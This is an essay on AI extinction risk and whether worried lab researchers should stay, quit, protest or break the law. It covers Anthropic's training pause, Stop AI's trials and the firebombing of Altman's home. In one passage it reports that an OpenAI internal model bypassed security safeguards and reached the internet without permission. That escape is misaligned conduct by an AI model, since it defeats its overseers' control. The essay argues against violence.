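A dog bite can need urgent treatment even when the harm is neither close nor likely. Rabies usually takes weeks or months to cause symptoms, and most dogs don't carry it. But the vaccine works only before symptoms appear, and after that nearly everyone dies. If the dog belongs to a neighbour and seems healthy, a doctor can often watch it for ten days before deciding whether to vaccinate, because a dog that was infectious when it bit will fall ill by then. If the dog ran off into the woods, the doctor can learn nothing by waiting, and the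 patient should start the injections at once.

AI risk could be like the bite of the dog that ran off. Nobody knows whether or when a superintelligence would kill people, but the last chance to prevent this may come long before anyone dies. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes a common belief among AI researchers that "there are no draws in the AI race". They think the first lab whose AI can improve itself would pull so far ahead that its system could stop everybody else's research. If so, the last chance passes when that system gets beyond human control, even if it does nothing terrible for years.

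Because prevention takes preparation, the last chance to begin comes even earlier. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs warned in an open letter, quoted by Reece (2026), that society "may need the option to buy time". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), added that slowing down takes cooperation between companies and eventually governments, and that without groundwork "it will be too late". If superintelligence arrives in year *A*, and a preventive measure takes *L* years to set up and take effect, the last chance to begin is *A* − *L*. If *L* is eight years and *A* is 2050, we can begin as late as 2042, but if *A* is 2030, we should have begun in 2022, and the only hope is to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying it to 2040,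 according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Not knowing the date is therefore a poor reason to relax. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he repeats his advice to stop the car. A defender of the labs could reply that the car is taking a sick passenger to hospital. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

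### How far the forecasts diverge

People who follow AI closely disagree about *A*, and even about whether superintelligence is coming soon. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on whether worried lab staff should quit, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything humans do, which would make it a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial revolution or the internet. The other thinks a superintelligence able to destroy the world might be less than three years away. Buterin thinks anyone with more than medium confidence about where we are going is "totally crazy".

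Amodei is closer to the second school. He thinks we are a few years from "a country of geniuses in a data center", according to the introduction to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. As the head of a frontier lab, he has seen models that outsiders haven't, but he also has a commercial interest in people expecting rapid progress.

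Amodei's milestone is also different. A country of geniuses could transform medicine even if none of its systems were a superintelligence, which would have to far exceed the best humans. Someone who accepts his date could therefore still expect *A* to be much later. But the geniuses might work on building a superintelligence and bring *A* closer.

All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how likely it is to harm anyone. Reaching Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction also requires estimating how likely such an AI is to have bad aims and escape control. But the forecasts still matter for judging when the last chance to act will be. Someone who expects superintelligence in about 2040, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within three years, should also prepare for the early date, because any precaution against that case has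 to begin now.

### When it is right to wait

Suppose a precaution costs 10, the disaster it would prevent costs 100, and there is a 20% chance that the disaster is on its way. Taking the precaution today costs 10, while never taking it costs 20 on average. Now suppose that in a year we will know whether the danger is real, and that the precaution will work just as well then. If we wait, there is only a 20% chance that we will need to take the precaution, so waiting is the best choice, with an average cost of 2.

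If there is also a 75% chance that the last opportunity to act passes during the year, then waiting when the danger is real means losing 100 three times in four and 10 otherwise, for an average of 77.5. The danger has a 20% chance of being real, so the average loss from waiting is 15.5. We should act today, because that loses only 10. The two options break even when the chance of losing the opportunity is 44%.

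The date of the disaster is not part of this calculation and matters only because it affects when the last chance to act passes and how much we can learn before then. Likelihood still matters. If the chance of disaster were 5%, the expected loss from doing nothing would be only 5, and the precaution would not be worth taking even on the last possible day.

We can learn something about AI by waiting. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company found out in time to act. But current models may not teach us much about superintelligence, the case that matters most. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that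 developers would have to align a superintelligence on the first try. If that is right, we might learn whether they had succeeded only when it was too late to correct a failure.

People also disagree about how much harm a precaution would do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks stopping AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with stopping it too little, since people would hardly forget about such a useful technology forever. She compares those who worry about stopping too much to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

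About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to no more deaths, on average, than about a 0.75% chance of killing everyone alive. So someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate should accept the delay if it lowers the risk to 9%, but someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should refuse, at least on this very generous assumption about what AI can cure and counting only people now alive. Grace's comparison is therefore reasonable for those who share her fears, although the people who died during the delay would never receive AI's benefits.

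### What one researcher can do

A single researcher can't stop the development of AI for a year, but she can do several other things:

- stay and work on safety
- refuse certain tasks, such as helping to train a more capable model
- speak publicly about the danger
- quit
- persuade colleagues to leave with her

A researcher can also combine these options. Coxon quit and spoke out, while the people who signed the July letter spoke out together and kept their jobs. In the comments on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal to lab staff to resign, one person proposed a strike to make the companies drop capabilities research in favour of alignment, and recommended forming a union. Another liked the idea but worried that the union would put salaries ahead of survival.

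Since autumn 2026 this debate has had a slogan, SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander coined it for a view he opposes. As he defines it, SURA's supporters want every employee who takes alignment seriously to quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its rivals (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Buterin defends a narrower version in *Contra Scott on SURA*, in which employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave immediately and explain their concerns to the world's media and governments.

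Alexander also wants a global pause. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues that we probably won't get one, and that much of our hope then lies in having people who care about alignment inside the leading companies. A campaign that persuades them to leave would, on this argument, leave us worse off without a pause. Mowshowitz agrees that a pause is unlikely and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects, though he is unsure, that resignations would help even without a pause if campaigners don't take the idea to extremes.

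### Would someone else do the job?

A commenter below the appeal to lab staff, who put the chance that AI kills us all above 50%, still advised them to stay. The reasoning was roughly this:

1. If a worried researcher leaves, her company will replace her with someone almost as good at capabilities research.
2. So her leaving will hardly slow the company down.
3. Her replacement will care much less about the danger.
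4. Some day the company may face a decision about whether to pause, and it will help to have worried people in the building.
5. So humanity is probably safer if she stays.

People often use the first two steps without the others. *Making Sense of the Death Race* imagines an OpenAI researcher who thinks the company will destroy the world with or without her, so she may as well have the salary. It also quotes Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". If the first two steps are correct, they show that leaving would do little good, but not that staying does any. To do good by staying, a researcher must do something her replacement wouldn't, such as objecting to an unsafe training run, and she should be able to say what it is.

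A defender of quitting can deny that researchers are so easy to replace. Companies offer their best people enormous salaries, which would be odd if the next candidate were nearly as good. Critics of the labs also point out that breakthroughs often came from a handful of people working on an idea that few colleagues believed in, so the field might look quite different if those people had quit. This is plausible for the handful, but not for most staff. The argument for staying also depends on some people being hard to replace. If a company could easily find another worried researcher, it wouldn't matter whether this one stayed to argue for a pause.

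Another reply is that a resignation can matter as a signal even if the company quickly replaces the researcher. After Coxon left, public attention to AI risk surged, and the heads of frontier labs drew more attention to it by calling for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. But this reaction was very unusual. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writes that people had been trying to raise alarm about AI risk for years, mostly without lasting effect. By September 2026 the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's results in mathematics had made the public more receptive, and Coxon had no idea how strong the reaction would be. Someone who copies him can't count on the same conditions, and newspapers may give later resignations much less coverage. A researcher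 can also resign only once, which is a reason to wait until people will listen, as long as the last chance to act hasn't passed by then.

The remaining reply is that she shouldn't take part in something so dangerous, whatever effect her leaving has. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably speed up the research. If only results count, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation that other people's choices have largely fixed.

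Many readers feel that George may refuse the job, and some feel that he must. The case against working at a frontier AI lab is stronger than George's in one way, because the lab's product might kill people even if everybody meant to use it well. It is weaker in another, because George's laboratory exists to make weapons, while a frontier lab also makes things that help people. As with the worker at the pump, the reply from complicity applies most strongly to researchers who make models more capable.

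### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. One point is a one-in-ten-million change in the chance of human extinction. A researcher's capabilities work would add 10 points of risk if nobody else did it. Her replacement would do 90% as much, so by leaving she removes only 1 point. There is also a 1% chance that her public resignation sets off a reaction that removes another 100 points, which reduces the risk by 1 more point on average. Quitting therefore removes 2 points on average. If she stays and argues for caution inside the company, she removes 3 points, so staying is the better choice in this example.

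Let *r* be her replacement's output as a fraction of hers, *s* the chance of a large public reaction and *v* the value of her influence inside the company. On results alone, she should quit if

10(1 − *r*) + 100*s* > *v*.

If her replacement would do only half as much, quitting is worth 6 points and she should leave. The same is true if the chance of a public reaction is 5% instead of 1%. But if she sits in the meetings where the company decides what to train, *v* might be 10, and then she should stay in all these cases.

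Now suppose that nine colleagues are in her original position. Each of them would do better to stay than to leave alone. If all ten left together, the company would struggle to find ten good replacements at once, so *r* might fall to 0.7 and their leaving would remove 30 points. The chance of a large public reaction might rise to 20%, which is worth another 20 points. The total of 50 points is more than the 30 they would give up in influence, so all ten should leave together.

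They could get round this by each promising to resign once the other nine have made the same promise. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests something similar for companies. A company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. He admits such promises are hard for companies, because it may be unclear whether a rival's behaviour counts as following. Ten colleagues can check by counting signatures, although they still have to find one another without alerting their manager.

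Nobody knows the values of *r*, *s* and *v*. One machine-learning specialist, who decided about ten years ago not to advance capabilities, wrote in an online discussion that it was still very hard to estimate how much difference this had made. Estimates of *v* are also easy to inflate, since a researcher who wants to keep her job has an incentive to believe that the company listens to her. Some people hope to be useful at the end, when Anthropic would use its lead over rivals to pause and work on alignment. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects this lead to be less than a month, which would leave them little time to help.

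### The doomed climber

The case for staying assumes that safety work makes things safer. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer an argument that it may do the opposite. In their example, you are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it can't prevent this fall. It can only let her climb higher before she falls, so you shouldn't give it to her.

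The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't try to make AI safe. The philosophers present this more as a puzzle than as practical advice, and they ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They allow for a good deal of uncertainty. There may be spikes or pillows on the ground, so a high fall sometimes does less damage than a low one. But even in the version they call "non-deterministic", they assume that failure is certain.

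The argument fails without that certainty. Suppose the cliff has three pitches and then a safe summit. A fall from the first pitch does 1 unit of harm, a fall from the second 10, and a fall from the third 100. Chalk cuts the chance of falling on each pitch from 50% to 10%. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Without chalk | With chalk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the summit | 12.5% | 72.9% |
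| Average pitch of the fall, if she falls | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Expected harm | 15.5 | 9.1 |

A climber with chalk gets higher, so if she falls, the fall is worse, as the argument requires. She should still have the chalk, because it makes a fall much less likely.

That doesn't justify every safety measure. If we add a fourth pitch on which a fall does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 78 without chalk and 82 with it. Without certainty, whether chalk reduces expected harm depends on how much it helps and how much climbing is left.

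Cappelen and colleagues argue that failure is certain or close to it, because AI could keep becoming more dangerous without limit, while safety depends on fallible people and gets harder as it nears perfection. A climber who has a 10% chance of falling on every pitch of an endless cliff will eventually fall. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves with each pitch, the chances add up to no more than 20%, so she has at least an 80% chance of never falling, however long she climbs. The dispute is about whether safety can improve that fast. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, and Hubinger gives little reason for confidence, since he says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for superintelligence. These are reasons to doubt that we'll succeed, but they don't show that failure is certain.

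The philosophers also count any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people as a failure. It is much easier to be sure that AI will some day cause an accident of that size than that it will wipe us out, and they call complete confidence in an AI "Armageddon" implausible. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might frighten everyone into giving up the climb. The philosophers find this hope somewhat naive but admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

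It is useful for a researcher to ask whether her work resembles chalk. Work that makes a model pleasant and reliable enough to sell probably does, since the revenue funds the next stage of the climb. The philosophers look more favorably on handles fixed in the rock, which make climbing easier but also give the climber something to grab if she falls. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system might be such a handle. Research that convinces a company to hold back its next model isn't chalk, because it keeps the climber from going higher.

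### Six weeks at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

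Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that an insider would blow the whistle.

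Even if the pause is completely genuine, it seems to gain very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of six weeks, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Much of the rest is lost because Anthropic has stopped one activity but not the research around it, so its staff can keep finding better methods until January and then use them in the delayed run. Meanwhile, its rivals can carry on as before.

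Lifland has more hope for another of Amodei's measures. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. If this continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei would like legislation to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the contrast with a late start to one training run is believable, because only the wait between building a model and using it to build the next one interrupts the process that people fear most.

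If a whole company can gain only two or three days by stopping pretraining for six weeks, one pretraining researcher who resigns can gain next to nothing directly, unless she is among the few whose ideas set the field's direction. Anyone who thinks she should quit for the sake of the consequences must rely mainly on the signal her resignation sends or on colleagues who leave with her. Anthropic's delay may also be worth more as a demonstration that a leading lab can slow down and survive than for the days it gains. Lifland says the 14-day wait is good practice for longer ones. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement between countries, which no lab can bring about by itself.

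Häggström doesn't think good practice is enough. He generously assumes that we are six generations of models away from losing control and that nothing happens during the waits, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each generation, as Amodei would, gives humanity an extra 84 days. He writes that he would normally be delighted with three more months of life, but that Amodei could also abandon the project. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. If he is right, Anthropic owes us even a delay of two or three days, and a researcher on the pretraining team should stop work even if her replacement starts on Monday.

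## Law, employers and other channels for acting on a danger

Suppose a lifeguard is on duty at Singer's pond. A passer-by who sees the child should shout to the lifeguard, and wade in herself if he is slow. If he says the child is only playing, she may still wade in, because at worst she will get wet and annoy the child. But she may not knock the lifeguard down, or drain the pond while other people are boating on it. Singer's original case doesn't help us set these limits, because nobody in it is in charge of the pond.

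Many people around AI researchers have some authority over the danger, including managers, regulators, judges, legislators and, indirectly, voters. An institutional channel is an established way to get these people to act. To work out when someone may bypass these channels, we need source cases in which a person breaks the law even though police and courts exist.

### Necessity as a checklist

A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin to stay alive. Lawyers call her defence necessity, which Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) sums up as an excuse for illegal conduct that prevents some more serious harm. The wording differs between courts, but American judges usually look for four things:

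- The harm was imminent.
- There was no lawful alternative.
- The defendant could reasonably expect the act to prevent the harm.
- The act did less harm than the defendant was trying to prevent.

Defence of others has similar conditions, but it permits force against an attacker, whereas the owner of the cabin has done nothing wrong. In Miller's comparison with parents who denounce a threat to their children, lab staff are the attackers. The AI researcher David Krueger gave the companies that role when he said at a press conference before a protester's trial that they "have put a gun to all of our heads".

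On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The lawyer for Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser of the group and a former college professor in her late sixties, planned to plead necessity. The jury convicted her on all four charges, although the AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge dismissed one charge on free-speech grounds, and Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail. Her fear of superintelligence did not persuade the jurors that she was justified in breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026).

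KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". Judges tend to read "imminent" strictly, and OpenAI's staff were not about to kill anyone by going to work that day. But imminence may matter mainly as evidence that there is no time to call for help. If a kidnapper tells his captive that he will shoot her on Friday, and then falls asleep on Tuesday, she may surely hit him on Tuesday. The last chance to prevent an AI disaster might likewise come long before the harm, so activists can fairly object to a strict rule about timing. However, the captive can't telephone the police, and without imminence her defence depends heavily on having no other way out.

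Police officers told the protesters at OpenAI that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused, according to the SF District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*. A protest on the sidewalk would not have stopped OpenAI, as Kaufmyn might point out, but the padlock did not stop it either. If the aim was publicity, the sidewalk offered some of that too, though probably less. Reichstadter says the blockades got attention around the world, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial.

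A federal appeals court took a harder line in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), after protesters splashed fake blood around a tax office because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The judges held that necessity never excuses people who break a law to protest against something other than that law, partly because they can always petition Congress. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but its reasoning would count against Kaufmyn, who doesn't object to trespass law itself.

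Some climate activists have had a better claim that their act would work. *This Landmark Trial of Climate Activists Puts the Political System Itself* (Stephenson, 2018) covers the Valve Turners, who shut down a tar-sands pipeline and relied on a necessity defence in a Minnesota court. The judge acquitted them for lack of evidence before the jury could consider that defence. Closing a valve stops some oil for a while. The San Francisco blockade could work only by persuading people, because chaining an office door does not interrupt a training run in a distant data centre.

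The remaining condition is proportion, which the blockade easily meets. A locked door is trivial compared with human extinction, even if extinction is unlikely. But almost any crime looks proportionate to someone who multiplies a small probability by eight billion lives, so proportion can't be the only test. After a court had set a January 2025 trial date for Reichstadter and his co-founder, Stop AI explained their planned necessity plea by writing that "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". This describes the harm but omits the other conditions, which are the ones that restrain people who are frightened and possibly mistaken.

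### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of throwing a Molotov cocktail over the fence and of threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

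Stop AI condemned the attack, as did PauseAI, a larger movement that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI and rejects all law-breaking. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups denied the suspect had ever been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and someone told him firmly that it would. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised when constant talk of imminent extinction drives someone to extreme action.

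Her point was about what causes violence. Some opponents of AI regulation make a different claim, that anyone who sincerely believed in the danger would have good reason to be violent. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, answers them. He is a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he thinks superintelligence would very probably kill us all. His argument against private violence runs roughly like this:

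1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere.
2. So a remedy must be effective everywhere.
3. An attack on one person, company or data centre leaves all the others working.
4. So private violence can't prevent the disaster, though a law that states enforce worldwide might.

To support the third step, Yudkowsky argues that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut the company down, its owners would replace him. If Google gave up AI research altogether, the researchers would move to other firms, and if a government ruined one firm, its rivals would buy the chips. He contrasts this with campaigns against coal, where stopping one power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He thinks closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

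Yudkowsky proposes concentrating the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He accepts that this relies on force, including a conventional airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails. But he distinguishes lawful force from private violence because people can predict lawful force and avoid it. A taxpayer knows that nobody will use force against her if she pays. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest suffers an injustice, but he at least knows how to stay out of prison. If anyone with strong convictions might turn violent, nobody can learn all the rules they must follow to be safe.

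Yudkowsky then asks how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. He answers that it doesn't matter how sure you are, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

A commenter thought this missed how an attacker reasons. Someone who attacks Altman believes Altman is helping to cause the danger, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The commenter proposed two closer comparisons: a father who kills smokers so that his daughter's cancer won't return, and a crusader against cancer who bombs nuclear power plants.

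The commenter is right about the example. Killing puppies is so obviously useless that, by using it as his example, Yudkowsky assumes the point an attacker would dispute. But he argues that an attack would be useless because the industry replaces people easily, and that argument doesn't depend on the puppies. The commenter's own cases also support Yudkowsky, since attacking something that contributes to a harm doesn't necessarily reduce the harm. Smoking causes cancer, but killing smokers would do almost nothing for one particular girl. If someone bombed the nuclear plants, utilities would burn more coal, and the dirtier air would probably cause more cancer than the plants had.

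Still, replaceability alone doesn't prove that violence achieves nothing. By Yudkowsky's own account, removing part of the industry gains a little time, and another commenter suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten people out of the industry. So his argument also depends on his claim that a movement loses the sympathy of the public and politicians when it turns to violence. A reader who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Others replied that violent movements tend to conceal their violence once they have won, and that few academics want to publish a paper in favour of violence. This evidence is fairly weak, but events in April fit Yudkowsky's view. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with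 members of Congress, and when she landed she faced questions about a firebombing.

Throwing a firebomb at someone's home is wrong even if it works, because the duty not to harm people doesn't lapse whenever breaking it would be useful. Most people would give this moral argument before the practical one, that violence doesn't work. Yudkowsky chose the practical argument because it should convince people who are unmoved by the moral one, but anyone who relies on it alone has to keep checking whether violence has started to work.

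### What a researcher can use in late 2026

A researcher usually begins with her employer. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders describes doing this at OpenAI, where he spent three years preparing for AI smarter than people. The company was drafting a framework that graded risks up to "Critical", a level that included systems able to cause millions of deaths. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at that level. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release systems rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk.

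The internal channel partly worked. The chief executive could still overrule the safety group that advised him. Saunders felt that the leadership ignored his other proposals, and he eventually resigned. OpenAI then presented him with an agreement under which departing staff could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. It began to undo these agreements only after they became public. Many, perhaps all, of the people who had spoken up about the framework have since left too.

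He drew eight principles from this experience and from the history of the atomic bomb:

1. Seek as broad and legitimate an authority for your decisions as circumstances allow.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for your opponent to win against the risks of racing.
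6. Seriously attempt alternatives to racing.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

Saunders's first principle is that, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest should take part in any decision that risks a disaster, and he would not exclude foreigners or the general public. He doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. He accepts secrecy as a reason to consult fewer people only if there is real intelligence of a specific threat.

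His principles about racing also let us apply the necessity checklist to the labs. A company that builds dangerous AI because a worse company would otherwise build it first is in effect pleading necessity. We can then ask whether the rival is close, whether the company has tried anything else, whether the rival's victory would be bad enough to justify the risk, and whether the company's own victory would prevent the disaster. Anthropic would have trouble answering the last question if Hubinger is right that it has no plan yet for superintelligence. California juries must also consider whether the defendant substantially contributed to the emergency, which a frontier lab could hardly deny doing.

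A researcher whose employer won't listen can go to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to officials or to a superior. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and it doesn't protect posts on X. Whistleblower laws more commonly protect people who report something illegal, but trying to build a superintelligence is legal.

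Outside evaluators now offer another route. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A worried researcher may therefore find an evaluator in the building who understands her work and doesn't report to her manager. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic, whose risk report it called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in October. But evaluators can only publish what they find, and they can't stop a training run.

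Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But keeping a model off the European market doesn't stop a company from training it in California, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing unreleased models. In the United States, three major bills, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

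Courts are less promising than they look, because judges decide particular legal claims, not whether a technology is too dangerous. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of turning to profit without his knowledge. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge told the lawyers Stuart Russell could not testify about extinction or catastrophe. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Kaufmyn's lawyer had subpoenaed Altman to testify at her trial, but the court quashed the subpoena.

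Lawful protest is open to everyone, including researchers. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that a nationwide demonstration in October 2026 called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate it. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December. Reichstadter had gone without food there for 30 days the year before, demanding a meeting with Amodei. He stopped when his body began to shut down, having received no response.

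### When the channels have failed

Campaigners can object that this record shows they have tried the ordinary channels without success. Saunders spoke up, lost confidence in the people above him and left. Reichstadter went on hunger strike and got no reply. Congress has had years of warnings and has passed none of the three bills. Campaigners can argue that a passer-by has shouted enough if the lifeguard has repeatedly refused to look.

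However, a channel can fail in different ways, just as a lifeguard may be absent, slow, or convinced after a careful look that the child is safe. The passer-by has to rely on her own judgement if he is absent, but if he disagrees with her, she should at least consider that he might be right. Saunders's complaint is mostly about absence, since he saw nobody at OpenAI who could hold its leaders to account. Congress so far looks slow, because its members are arguing over competing bills. If it debated a ban on superintelligence and voted it down, campaigners would have lost, but they would have had a hearing.

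A commenter on Yudkowsky's post denied that only states can use force legitimately, citing Parliament's war on Charles I in defence of norms that the king was breaking. The commenter argued that people without recourse can be expected to defend themselves, and that we should not even hope that sane people will hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The historical point is a good one and would matter a great deal in a country that imprisoned critics of AI. It has little bearing on the United States in 2026, where critics can vote, publish, sue and lobby. A lone attacker also can't claim, as Parliament could, to speak for a large part of the country.

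Which actions are justified when other channels fail depends largely on who would be harmed. Open dissent mainly hurts the dissenter, so a researcher needn't wait for every other channel to fail before she tells the public that she thinks her company's plans are reckless. She has more reason to wait if she would have to reveal secrets, especially technical ones that would help someone else build the same thing. A hunger strike also mainly hurts the striker, though it puts moral pressure on its target, and it would be terrible for someone to die seeking attention that may never come.

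Civil disobedience burdens other people, such as employees who can't get through a chained door. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described it as a public, nonviolent breach of law that aims to change laws or policies, by people whose willingness to accept the legal consequences shows that they are sincere. He thought it could be justified against serious injustice once normal appeals to the majority had failed. Someone who pleads necessity, by contrast, asks the court to excuse her. Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity, but she also said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. The jury could therefore have been right to convict her even if the blockade was morally justified.

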